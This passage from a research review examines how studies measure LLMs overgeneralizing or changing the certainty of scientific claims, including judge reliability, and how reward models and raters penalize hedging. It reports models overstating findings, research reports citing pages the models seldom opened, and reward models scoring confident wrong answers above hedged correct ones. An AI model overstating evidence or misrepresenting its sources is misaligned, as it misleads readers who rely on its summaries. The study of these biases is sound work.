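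### Coding grammar by hand

The coders in the 2025 study looked for generics, present-tense results and recommendations. Anyone who knows the rules can point to these features in a text, so coders should mostly agree. Peters and Chin-Yee report agreement as kappa, which corrects for the agreement that guessing would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of texts that two coders classified the same way, and p_e is the share expected by chance. The kappas ranged from 0.79 to 0.95. If half the texts were generalized, so that chance agreement was 50%, the coders would have agreed on about 90 to 98 of every 100 texts. Even the lower figure is good enough to trust LLaMA 3.3's net count of 69 in 100 medical abstracts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's net count of 11 is less certain, because the coders might have disagreed about roughly that many texts.

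Peters and Chin-Yee describe only the third coder as blind to the source. If the two main coders knew which texts came from a chatbot, their expectations could have swayed them in borderline cases. The good overall agreement suggests that this didn't happen often.

A bigger weakness is that the rules can count a summary as restricted even when it drops the study's limits. "The drug lowered blood pressure in older adults" omits the diagnosis, the dose and the 12-week length of the invented trial, but it would count as restricted because it is in the past tense. A model could therefore get a perfect score just by writing every summary in the past tense.

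### Scoring one text at a time

Hand coding is slow, so some researchers have trained classifiers to rate certainty. Pei and Jurgens (2021) trained one on human ratings of scientific findings. It labels a sentence as certain, uncertain or neither on each of six aspects, such as the numbers in it or how the authors frame it. Wuehrl and colleagues (2024) used a single overall rating, from 1 (uncertain) to 4 (certain).

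Belem and colleagues tested both classifiers before deciding to use a model judge. The second wasn't public, so they trained their own version on the same data with the two lowest ratings merged. It classified 61% of test sentences correctly into three classes, whereas labeling every sentence "certain" would have been right 42% of the time. They had picked this version over dozens of others by its results on the same test sentences, so 61% is probably a little too high.

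To see whether the classifiers could detect small changes, the researchers had GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro alter a few words in each of 400 findings, once to lower its certainty and once to raise it. Each sentence's score was the classifier's probability of "certain" minus its probability of "uncertain", so scores could range from −1 to 1. With the retrained classifier, the median change in score was −1.03 for the lowered versions but only 0.04 for the raised ones.

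One of Pei and Jurgens's classifiers labeled the sentence "These findings suggested the importance of liver pathogenesis in SMA" as "certain" with a probability of 0.997 (SMA is a muscle-wasting disease). Changing "suggested" to "strongly support" raised the probability to 0.999. The first probability is too high for a hedged sentence and leaves almost no room for an increase.

Scores saturate like this because they measure the probability that a sentence belongs in the "certain" class, not how certain it sounds. A classifier that sorted people into short, medium and tall would give someone of 6'4" a probability of being tall near 100%, and could hardly give someone of 6'8" a higher one. If human raters put "shows" and "proves" in the same class, training would not teach the classifier to score them differently. Drops in certainty are easier to detect because changing "is" to "may be" often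 moves a sentence into another class.

A newer model, gpt-5.4-nano, had the same problem. When Belem and colleagues asked it to rate each text by itself from 0 to 1, it often gave the original and the altered version identical scores. They attribute this to the request, which didn't show what a higher level of certainty would look like.

### Comparing two texts

A pairwise judge receives both versions of a finding at once. In an early test, gpt-5.4-mini correctly identified 99 of 100 lowered versions and 91 of 100 raised ones.

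It did less well when nothing had changed. Of 100 pairs with roughly equal certainty, the judge called 62 a tie and gave inconsistent answers on 25, which the main study would also have counted as ties. It reported a change in the other 13, with nine rises and four falls. If real paraphrases produced false alarms at a similar rate, noise could account for much of gpt-5.4-nano's 12.5% distortion rate on simplified radiology sentences, but not for the 75% that Gemini reached in news style. (The main study used a different prompt with five possible answers, so its false alarm rate may differ.)

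Swapping the order of the two texts also reversed the verdict for between 10% and 18% of pairs in the news task, partly because the judge tended to analyze the second text more thoroughly. The researchers tried to settle these cases with GPT-5.1, but about a third remained unresolved.

Belem and colleagues then checked the judge against people. They recruited American adults with at least an undergraduate degree, and 129 of them rated 20 pairs each from a set of 240. To measure agreement, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement (D_o) with the disagreement expected by chance (D_e):

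$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The annotators' alpha was about 0.25, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This means they disagreed three-quarters as much as they would have by chance. Agreement among the general public might be lower, because annotators had to choose the majority's answer in at least four of five practice examples to take part.

This low figure is compatible with the high kappas for grammar. Readers can more easily disagree about whether "highlight" sounds surer than "point to" than about whether a verb is in the present tense. The grammar coders were also experts who applied written criteria and chose between two options, while the annotators had five. Agreement also depends on the size of the difference. When three of Belem's team rated a sample of the artificially altered findings, their kappa was about 0.74 for the raised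 and lowered versions but 0.22 for those meant to be equal.

High agreement between coders doesn't make a measure meaningful. Coders could agree perfectly about tense even if readers took "helps" and "helped" to mean the same thing, as readers largely did in Clelland and Haigh's headline experiment.

Because individuals disagreed so much, Belem and colleagues used the average human rating of each pair as their standard. They compared ratings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two sets of ratings put the same items in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The judge's tau with the human consensus was 0.47, while the average annotator's tau with the consensus of the others was 0.34. Ignoring ties, this means the judge would put two randomly chosen items in the same order as the consensus about 74% of the time, compared with 67% for the average annotator.

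The judge is therefore a better single rater than a typical person. It also did better than the retrained classifier, whose tau was about 0.16 lower. But it gets about a quarter of these orderings wrong, so it is a poor guide to any one summary. It is more useful for averages over hundreds of texts, as long as its errors don't favor one model.

### Checklists and scores based on evidence

A judge can also answer a list of specific questions. Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, had a model break faithfulness into general qualities such as accuracy and attribution, then write questions about each one. A judge answers every question on a scale from 1 to 10. A small neural network, trained on English examples with human labels, uses the average score for each quality to classify the text as faithful or unfaithful.

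They tested this on summaries of news articles in eight other languages and measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on faithful summaries and its accuracy on unfaithful ones. Guessing would score 50%. Their method scored 74.9%, compared with 70.1% for a judge that only gave a verdict. Two earlier checklist methods, CheckEval and RocketEval, scored 71.5% and 72.0%.

These results concern faithfulness in general, so they don't show how well a checklist would catch a missing time limit. That would depend on its wording, since "Does the summary cover the same period as the source?" should catch the omission but "Is the summary accurate?" might not. A checklist shows which answer led to a bad score, but it can't catch an error that none of its questions cover.

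Some instruments compare a claim with the evidence for it. In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) took 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers. Eight models found the relevant text, tables and figures in the rest of each paper and scored each claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). The models then scored each claim again after being given the peer reviews, which raised the average score by only 0.028. The researchers used these scores to train a smaller model to do the same task.

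Two evaluators with PhD-level expertise rated 30 of the claims, and the alpha between their ratings and the automatic scores was 0.62. The researchers had chosen claims from across the full range of scores, and extreme cases are easier to agree on, which may partly explain why this alpha is so much higher than the 0.25 for certainty. The margin of error is also wide with only 30 claims.

Unlike the 2025 coding, this method tests whether a claim is warranted, so it should detect an exaggerated conclusion even if a chatbot copied it from an abstract. James and colleagues designed their instrument for authors' own claims, so anyone applying it to chatbot summaries would have to validate it again.

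The smoothing score also uses evidence, but from several documents. Singha Roy and colleagues validated their judge, GPT-5, with two annotators who scored the same 73 claims without knowing which system had written them:

| | Same score | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 and annotator 2 | 58% | 96% |
| Judge and annotator 1 | 56% | 93% |

The judge agreed with an annotator about as well as the two annotators agreed with each other. The annotators' kappa was 0.62 on the simpler question of whether a claim was materially smoothed (a score of 3 or more). However, annotator 1 agreed with the judge on only 62% of the claims it flagged as materially smoothed, so published rates such as 51% for Claude Opus 5.5 could be too high by this annotator's standard. The 62% alone isn't enough to correct those rates, because the annotator may also have flagged claims that the judge passed.

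To test separately whether the evidence behind the scores was useful, the researchers gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the evidence extracted for their own reports and asked for a revision. On a rubric written by experts, Luna's reports gained 4.4 points and Sonnet's gained 12.0, slightly more than when the models had the full documents. The revised reports were two to three times as long as the originals, which probably helped, but revisions written without new material were about 1.5 times as long and gained about a point or less. This suggests that the extracted evidence contained useful information, but it doesn't prove that the judge weighed it correctly.

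### One sentence, several verdicts

LLaMA 3.3 70B's sentence about the aspirin trial shows how much these instruments' results can differ. The abstract stated that aspirin "resulted in a significantly higher rate" of clots than enoxaparin within 90 days of a hip or knee replacement for osteoarthritis, and the model wrote that the study "suggests that enoxaparin is more effective".

Only the verdict from hand coding has been published. The others in this table are predictions based on how each instrument works:

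| Instrument | Verdict on LLaMA's sentence |
|---|---|
| Hand coding | overgeneralized (published) |
| Certainty classifier | probably unchanged or less certain |
| Pairwise judge | probably less certain than the original |
| Checklist with general questions | probably faithful |
| Checklist with questions about patients and time | unfaithful, since the diagnosis and the 90 days are missing |
| Score against the trial's evidence | probably partly overstated |

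Peters and Chin-Yee list the sentence as a change from a non-generic claim to a generic one. The word "suggests" did not affect their verdict, but it would probably decide the pairwise judge's, because the judge's instructions list "suggests" as a sign of uncertainty. Peters and Chin-Yee's method would then correctly record the summary as too broad, while the pairwise judge would correctly record it as too cautious.

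The classifier's score is harder to predict. The classifier could give a lower score because of "suggests", or it could rate both sentences as almost fully certain, as it did with the sentence about the liver. A score based on the trial's evidence would depend on how strictly the rater treated the missing limits. If most people who have these operations have osteoarthritis, a lenient rater might not lower the score for leaving out the diagnosis.

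Belem and colleagues report a similar case, which they chose as an extreme example of disagreement between the pairwise judge and Pei and Jurgens's classifier. The original stated that raising crop yields "is therefore shown to be more effective" at reducing land use when combined with other measures. The model's version began "The results suggest". The judge rated the model's version as less certain than the original, but the classifier rated it as more certain.

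The judge's ratings aren't always more convincing than the retrained classifier's. The judge caught a lost hedge that the classifier missed, when a heart that "appears top normal in size" became "a normal size". But it also gave its highest rating for added certainty to a sentence saying that fluid around the heart was "difficult to determine", where the radiologist had written that it "would be difficult to exclude". Most readers would probably see little difference between the two phrases.

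### Judges and models from the same developer

OpenAI models judged both 2026 studies and also did best in them, which could reflect a bias towards their own family.

For changes in certainty, the evidence is against it. Belem and colleagues scored the same outputs again with the retrained classifier, which uses data and methods older than the GPT-5.4 models. Averaged over the four tasks, the percentage of outputs with changed certainty was:

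| Model | Pairwise judge | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 30.0 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 37.5 | 19.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.7 | 22.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.4 | 22.8 |

The classifier finds far fewer changes, as expected since it misses small ones, but it ranks the models in the same order. The lead of gpt-5.4-nano therefore doesn't depend on having a judge from its own family. The last three models are too close on the classifier to rank with confidence, and the order changes within individual tasks. For example, the classifier ranks Qwen ahead of gpt-5.4-nano on scientific paraphrases.

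The results are less consistent on the direction of the changes. According to the judge, Llama lowered the certainty of radiology sentences more often than it raised it, but according to the classifier, it raised certainty in 8% of them and lowered it in about 1%. The researchers had used this type of classifier to select the radiology sentences, choosing half of them because it rated them as uncertain. Those sentences had more room to rise than to fall on the same scale, so the classifier isn't an independent check here.

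The possible bias is harder to rule out for smoothing. The annotators didn't know which system had written each claim, which protects their own scores from this bias. But 73 claims split among seven systems would be only about ten each, too few to show whether GPT-5 scored Sol and Luna more leniently than a person would have. A second judge from another developer would be a better test.

### Why Claude's ranking changed

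The studies differ in much more than their judges:

| | 2025 summaries | 2026 rewrites | 2026 research reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models | 2, 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet | Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 5, Opus 5.5 |
| OpenAI models | GPT-3.5 Turbo to ChatGPT-4.5 | GPT-5.4 family | GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol |
| Main task | summarize one abstract | reword one sentence | answer a question from many sources |
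| Error counted | broader grammar | any change in certainty | conclusion stronger than its evidence |
| Scored by | people | gpt-5.4-mini | GPT-5 |
| Claude's best result | lowest net count | third of five in the main test | third of seven on every dataset |

No Claude model appears in more than one of the studies, so the newer ones may overgeneralize more than the older ones. Claude could also have lost its lead without changing, because OpenAI's recent models often add caution where its older ones broadened claims.

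The tasks also put different demands on a model. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed certainty far more often when writing in a news style than in plain paraphrases, and Peters and Chin-Yee never asked for a news style. To represent sources faithfully in a research report, a model first has to find and read them, but the Claude models seldom opened the pages they cited. A model that is careful with an abstract the user gives it could still overstate what it finds in search results.

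Llama 3.3 70B is the only model in more than one of the three studies, so it provides the best evidence of how much the measurement method matters. It was the worst of ten models under hand coding. Under the pairwise judge, it changed certainty more often than the other four models in the main test, but it raised the certainty of scientific findings no more often than it lowered it. The different tasks may explain part of this. But a model would also get both results if it often wrote sentences like the one about enoxaparin, which drops the limits and adds "suggests".

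Peters and Chin-Yee have put their summaries and codes online. Another team could run a pairwise judge on the same 4,900 summaries to see how much of the disagreement comes from the measurement method, since the models and task would be the same.

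## How raters and reward models treat hedged answers

Preference training could make chatbots overconfident only if the ratings behind it favored confident wording in some way. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this in *Relying on the Unreliable*. They counted hedges and boosters (phrases such as "I'm certain" that raise expressed certainty) in four collections of paired answers, and tested how a reward model trained on these collections scored each kind of wording.

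### Hedges in preference data

One of the collections was OpenAI's set of summary comparisons from the project by Stiennon and colleagues. The others held answers to questions, conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, and responses to synthetic instructions. Each pair consisted of a chosen text and a rejected one.

| | Chosen texts | Rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Contain a hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |
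| Contain a booster | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Hedges were about 12% more common in the rejected texts than in the chosen ones, and boosters were about 8% more common. Both differences are statistically significant but small. For hedges, the gap amounts to about one text in 180.

Zhou and colleagues also compared the kinds of wording directly and found that raters chose plain texts, which had neither hedges nor boosters, 9% more often than boosted ones. Raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than boosted ones. The researchers found only a small bias against hedges, although they had expected raters to like boosters.

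The list of hedges came from chatbots' answers to multiple-choice questions. The most common were "I'm not sure", "I cannot provide a definitive answer" and "it is possible", and neither "may" nor "suggests" appears by itself among the top 20. The count therefore mostly covers a model's doubts about its own answer, whereas a hedge in a research summary usually reports the researchers' doubts. A rater could dislike "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which is close to a refusal, but accept "the drug may help".

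Zhou and colleagues gave a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" with responses in 30 common phrasings, such as "I think it's". Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, those with added expressions of certainty scored 0.82, and hedged ones scored −1.86.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 5.9 points means that a rater would pick the plain statement over the hedged one more than 99% of the time. Human raters chose the plain text in at most about 55% of pairs, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.2. The reward model's penalty for hedging was thus roughly 30 times the gap in the human ratings.

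The test questions probably explain much of this difference. A hedge is a minor detail in a long answer, but it makes up most of a one-line answer like "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott", which is little help to someone who wants to know the capital of Mauritania. The 5.9 points are therefore weak evidence of how the same reward model would score a "may" in the middle of a research summary.

### Plain statements pass for confident ones

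People tend to read a plain statement as a confident one, so a bias against hedges may do harm even if raters also dislike boosters.

Zhou and colleagues had 25 Americans play a game with an imaginary AI agent called Marvin. Participants saw hard questions about capital cities with only the opening words of Marvin's answers, and decided whether to rely on each answer or look it up. They relied on Marvin 89.4% of the time when it used a booster, 86.3% with a plain statement and 9.5% with a hedge.

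The participants had no other information, so when Marvin expressed no doubt, they seem to have assumed he had none. The same could happen to someone reading a summary of the invented blood pressure trial. "The drug lowers blood pressure" contains no booster, but a reader who never sees the paper's "suggests" and "may" has no reason to think the researchers were unsure. Ratings that penalize hedges could therefore cause certainty inflation even if they never reward a word like "clearly".

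Mild expressions of doubt had less effect than strong ones. Participants relied on "Maybe it's" 16% of the time, "I think it's" 44% and "I'm fairly certain it's" 64%. The average of 9.5% comes largely from phrases such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's", which few research papers would use. In the survey by Peters and colleagues, where participants saw the whole claim and could judge it for themselves, a hedge made a generic research conclusion only slightly less credible.

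In other versions of the game, participants saw full answers and learned after each of 50 rounds whether Marvin had been right. For one group, Marvin gave five wrong answers with boosters during the first 20 rounds, and participants relied on those answers 73% of the time. They made the right choice in 76% of the first 20 rounds and 86% of the last 30, when Marvin's wording always matched his accuracy. Another group saw five correct answers with hedges instead, and made the right choice in 66% of the first 20 rounds and 98% of the last 30. Each group had only 25 people, but the results suggest that overconfidence does more lasting damage to users' judgment than excessive caution does.

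### Raters miss errors in assertive answers

Confident wording can also distract raters from mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They added instructions that the raters couldn't see, such as to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or to be "cautious, defensive and uncertain". Separate groups of crowdworkers then rated the outputs' quality, marked their errors and rated their assertiveness.

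To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers had marked too few factual errors and too few inconsistencies, where the output misrepresented information in the request. The shortfall was larger for assertive outputs than for cautious ones. When the request contains an article to summarize, an inconsistency is much the same as an unfaithful claim, so raters may be less likely to notice a missing limit in an assertive summary. The researchers concede that their own checks weren't strictly unbiased.

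Even the errors that crowdworkers marked had a limited effect on quality ratings. In another part of the study, with 900 outputs, refusing to answer lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors and inconsistencies lowered it much less. A summary that overstates a finding might therefore lose few points even if a rater notices the overstatement.

Assertiveness and quality were strongly correlated (0.68), but Hosking and colleagues point out that they can't tell which causes which. People may rate an answer highly because it sounds assertive, or they may find good answers more assertive.

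The cautious instruction changed the content of answers as well as their tone, because it told the model to respond as if it were unfamiliar with the topic. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model said it didn't know much about it and explained how to make regular gin. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24% under this instruction, so the researchers excluded refusals when comparing error rates. So raters who give such answers low marks aren't necessarily biased against caution.

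### Tests that keep the answer the same

Other researchers have avoided this problem by changing only the expressed confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took answers from RewardBench, a benchmark of better and worse answers to the same prompts. They made two copies of each answer and added a confidence score to each, between 7 and 10 on one copy and between 0 and 3 on the other.

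Reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy of an answer above the low-confidence copy, even when the answer was the worse one in its pair. When the researchers put low confidence numbers on the better answers and high ones on the worse answers, the reward models picked the worse answers much more often.

Leng and colleagues then trained a reward model further on examples that rewarded high confidence in good answers and low confidence in bad ones. Afterward, it gave higher scores to the low-confidence copies of the worse answers. Developers can therefore correct this bias with little effect on the model's ranking of ordinary answers. But research summaries don't normally include lines such as "Confidence: 9", so the test doesn't show how reward models treat hedging words.

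*One Bias After Another* (2026) describes a test with words, in which the researchers put an expression of uncertainty in front of correct and incorrect answers. Let C be a correct answer, I an incorrect one, and U the expression of uncertainty. A reward model that is capable of the task should produce scores in this order:

$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

A reward model should penalize a needless hedge in a correct answer but reward a hedge in an incorrect one, because the hedge at least warns the reader. Every reward model tested significantly preferred direct but incorrect answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites this work as evidence that reward models can score a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one.

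Model judges, which now supply many of the ratings, have a similar bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2025) found that every judge it tested, including GPT-4o, was biased against answers with hedges or boosters, and more strongly against hedges. OpenAssistant's reward model also scored plain statements highest and hedged ones lowest. *BiasReducer* (2026), a paper on correcting reward models, lists hedging as a style bias alongside length and sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts).

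*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and model judges favored both vague answers and jargon-heavy ones more than people did. This doesn't fit the idea that reward models simply favor definite answers. All four reward models in the study were trained on the same data, so others might behave differently.

An answer can be vague without being hedged. "The drug helps older adults" is vague about the patients and the length of treatment, but it expresses no doubt. A reward model that favors vagueness might therefore favor summaries that omit the limits of the research. This is a guess, since the study didn't test research summaries. But if reward models score vague answers higher than people do, a chatbot could learn to write them even though its raters would prefer more specific ones.

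### Model peer reviewers

In the most detailed recent test, *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used 504 whole papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that had accepted half of them. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each paper in a more confident style and in a more hedged one without changing its scientific content. In one passage from their own paper, for example, "predominantly favor" becomes "clearly favor" in the confident version and "tend to favor" in the hedged one.

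Six models then reviewed each version separately and rated it from 1 to 10. The middle columns show how often each version of the same paper got the higher rating. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Reviewer | Confident version higher (%) | Hedged version higher (%) | Average: original | Average: confident | Average: hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 8 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
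| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 6 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36 | 27 | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52 | 9 | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 36 | 10 | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55 | 19 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 |

All six models gave the hedged versions lower average ratings than both the confident versions and the originals. They also gave the confident versions higher marks for soundness, significance and evidence, although the experiments were the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the hedged one.

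The confident versions had no such consistent advantage over the originals. Two models rated them significantly higher, two rated them significantly lower, and the other two showed no significant difference. This comparison is a little unfair to the rewrites because Claude Opus 5 had instructions to remove all references to appendices, so only reviewers of the originals had reason to assume that missing details were in an appendix.

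To separate the effects of hedges and boosters, the researchers edited the rewrites and gave them to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash:

| Edit | Effect on ratings |
|---|---|
| Add hedges to the confident version | lower for all three models |
| Remove boosters from the confident version | lower for Claude only |
| Add boosters to the hedged version | lower for all three models |

The reward models penalized hedges without reliably rewarding boosters, much as the human raters did in the older preference data. Boosters may have lowered the scores of the hedged versions because a program inserted them using word lists and simple rules, which could easily produce clashes such as "clearly appears to".

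The rewrites changed hedging far more than boosting. The hedged versions had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, about nine times as many as the originals, while the confident versions had 3.2 boosters per 1,000 words, up from 1.9. The experiment therefore shows that models give lower scores to very heavy hedging, but not that they would do the same for an ordinary "may". The small increase in boosters also made any effect they had harder to detect.

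Some of the hedges arguably also changed the content. In a sample passage, "We therefore evaluate" became "We therefore attempt to assess", which could reasonably make a reader wonder whether the attempt succeeded. A reviewer who took off a point for that would be responding to the sentence's meaning.

For some models, the penalty is also small compared with the noise in their ratings. GPT-5.5's average ratings for the two versions differ by 0.14 points, while its repeated ratings of the same text have a standard deviation of 0.48. An author who submitted one paper would hardly notice the penalty. But a consistent bias like this would remain in training, where random errors largely cancel out over thousands of ratings.

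A model's ratings don't necessarily predict how it writes. GPT-5.5 rated hedged papers slightly lower here, but Liao and colleagues found that it added unsupported qualifications when they asked it to prepare paragraphs for peer review.

### Bias or good judgment?

Raters may have good reason to mark down hedged answers they can't check, because hedged answers are more often wrong. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models multiple-choice questions with four options, 53% of the answers with boosters were correct, compared with 32% of those with hedges. *Reward Bias Substitution* also cites research showing that models hedge and elaborate more when they are less confident.

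This can't explain why reward models prefer the more confident of two copies of the same bad answer. It also doesn't apply well to research summaries, where the "may" usually comes from the paper and removing it makes the summary less faithful. But a reward model that has learned from other tasks to associate hedges with bad answers could also penalize hedged summaries. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, trained their reward model on few summaries, so it had little chance to learn to distinguish hedges that come from the paper from those that go with bad answers.

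The small size of the bias in human ratings is a weaker objection, because training can magnify small differences. Even if raters preferred the unhedged version of otherwise identical answers only 52% of the time, training that reached its optimum would multiply the odds of the chatbot writing that version by about five, by the same arithmetic as for the two blood pressure summaries.

Some researchers doubt that ratings express preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer survey questions without having a real opinion, or make one up on the spot from whatever catches their attention. They analyzed two sets of ratings used in research on preference training. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's view of whether the prompt was harmful.

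Those ratings were about values and harm, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another. When two summaries differ only by one "may", neither is clearly better, so many raters might have no preference and choose at random. That would pull the results toward 50–50 and make any real bias look smaller than it is.

If raters with no real opinion still tend to pick the version that sounds surer, a reward model will learn that tendency as readily as it would a considered judgment. The raters' lack of opinion is a good reason to doubt that their ratings show what people want, but the ratings are just as likely to affect a chatbot.

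None of these studies asked people to choose between two summaries of the same paper that differed only in a hedge, which is a more serious gap. People might well prefer the hedged summary, since most respondents who chose a wording in the survey by Peters and colleagues picked the one with "This study suggests".

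## Whether preference training causes the overgeneralization

The argument that preference training causes overgeneralization has five premises:

1. Raters mark down cautious text.
2. The end of an answer weighs heavily in its rating.
3. Training on such ratings makes models less cautious.
4. The same pressure makes models broaden conclusions when they summarize research.
5. The effect is strongest in the closing summary, the last sentence or two of an answer, which state its takeaway.

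Peters and Chin-Yee proposed a version of this argument without the two premises about endings. Preference training could broaden conclusions even if endings played no role.

Zhou and colleagues found in preference data that human raters mark down cautious text, but only slightly. Raters plausibly do the same with research summaries, but this has not been tested.

### How much the ending counts

The idea that endings strongly affect people's judgments comes from psychology. According to the peak-end rule, people judge a past experience mostly by its most intense moment and its last one, and give little weight to how long the experience lasted.

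Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested the rule with cold water. In a short trial, 32 male students held one hand in painfully cold water (14 °C) for 60 seconds. In a long trial, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water warmed by about one degree but remained unpleasant. When the researchers asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one, although it included all the pain of the short one plus more.

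The students also turned a dial during each trial to report their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points in the last 30 seconds, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11, who felt little or no relief, split six to five in favor of the short trial. This suggests that the students who preferred the long trial did so because it ended better. In a repeat of the experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 participants chose the long trial.

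An earlier study by Varey and Kahneman shows how the rule works with numbers. Participants judged another person's ordeal from a series of discomfort ratings, taken every five minutes on a scale from 0 to 10. They considered the series 2-5-8-4 much less unpleasant than 2-5-8. The total discomfort is higher in the longer series (19 against 15), but the average of the peak and the end is lower:

$$\frac{8+4}{2} = 6 \quad \text{against} \quad \frac{8+8}{2} = 8$$

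Across all the series in that study, the peak and the end together accounted for 94% of the variance in people's judgments. Duration accounted for only 3% more. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) found a similar pattern when people watched short films, and another study found it in patients who had colonoscopies lasting between 4 and 69 minutes.

Rating summaries differs from the students' task because the students had only their memories, while a rater with two summaries on a screen can reread both. The peak-end rule also gives the peak as much weight as the end, so a glaring mistake in the middle of an answer could matter as much as a crisp last line. Kahneman and colleagues also suspected that the first moments dominate the memory of some experiences.

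No published study appears to have tested the peak-end rule on ratings of single chatbot answers. The closest evidence is in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with early chatbots such as BlenderBot, which replied six times per conversation. They marked whether each reply was engaging, human-like or interesting, then rated the whole conversation from 1 to 5. Their marks for later replies tended to predict the final rating more strongly than their marks for earlier ones, which the researchers describe as a possible recency bias.

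There are other possible reasons for this. Every conversation began with the worker typing "Hi!", so the first reply gave them little to judge. Workers also rated the conversation right after the last reply, when recency effects tend to be strongest. Reading a summary takes less time than holding a conversation, so raters probably still remember its first sentence well when they reach the last.

*Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025) links user satisfaction to the course of the whole conversation. Users were least satisfied when a strong first response gave way to an erratic conversation, and most satisfied when a poor start led to a very stable one. The effect of later parts of the conversation depended on what had come before.

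*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that human annotators slightly favored the second of two responses, by 5.1%. This could be a recency effect, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Either way, the result doesn't measure the effect of sentence order within a response.

*LLMAdBench* (2026) varied the position of an advertisement within an answer. Most of the model judges preferred answers with the ad at the end. Claude Opus 4.6 gave end placement a preference score of 0.688 when the ad had no label, compared with 0.281 for human readers. Judges might prefer an ad at the end because it interrupts the answer least there, so this result doesn't show that they give heavy weight to how an answer ends.

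### Reward models and endings

The evidence is a little better for reward models. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) tested whether two models could detect errors at different points in long responses. A Skywork reward model was better at detecting errors near the end. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, was better at detecting errors at the beginning or end than in the middle. The paper suggests that the Skywork model's training may explain its results, because the texts in each training pair usually start with the same instruction and differ only later.

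*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) measured how much reward models' scores changed when parts of solutions to reasoning problems were removed. Removing the last half of the steps often changed the scores more than removing the first steps did. But the last half usually contains the answer, so this may be weak evidence about summaries.

A reward model that is more sensitive to endings could also reduce overgeneralization. If it detects errors best in the last few sentences, it might be more likely to penalize an overstated conclusion there than one at the start. A decisive ending would raise the score only if the reward model favored decisiveness and failed to detect the overstatement.

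Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward models sometimes preferred poor summaries that ended by asking for advice. They did not report whether the same request would have scored as well in the first sentence. Researchers could test directly whether position matters by moving one sentence between the beginning and the end of a summary and comparing the ratings.

### Certainty before and after preference training

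Zhou and colleagues compared models from successive stages of training. In the GPT-3 family, they used davinci, which had only been pretrained; text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had also fine-tuned; and text-davinci-003, which had been through RLHF. They asked the models multiple-choice questions, using many prompts that encouraged them to express their certainty or explain their reasoning.

Among the GPT-3 models, the pretrained and fine-tuned ones used more hedges than boosters, while the RLHF model used more boosters than hedges. The pattern also reversed between the pretrained LLaMA 2 models and their chat versions, but the chat versions had been through both fine-tuning and RLHF, so this comparison can't show which stage caused the reversal. The GPT-3 comparison is more informative because it includes a model that had been fine-tuned but not trained with RLHF.

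This is the most direct evidence that preference training makes models less cautious, but it doesn't match the ratings very well. Raters in the preference data mildly disliked both boosters and hedges, so the ratings don't obviously explain why a model would use more boosters. But a drop in hedges alone could have reversed the balance between the two. Preference training also didn't shift every model in the same direction. Of the nine finished chatbots that Zhou and colleagues tested, six used significantly more boosters than hedges, but LLaMA 2 7B and Claude Instant leaned towards hedges.

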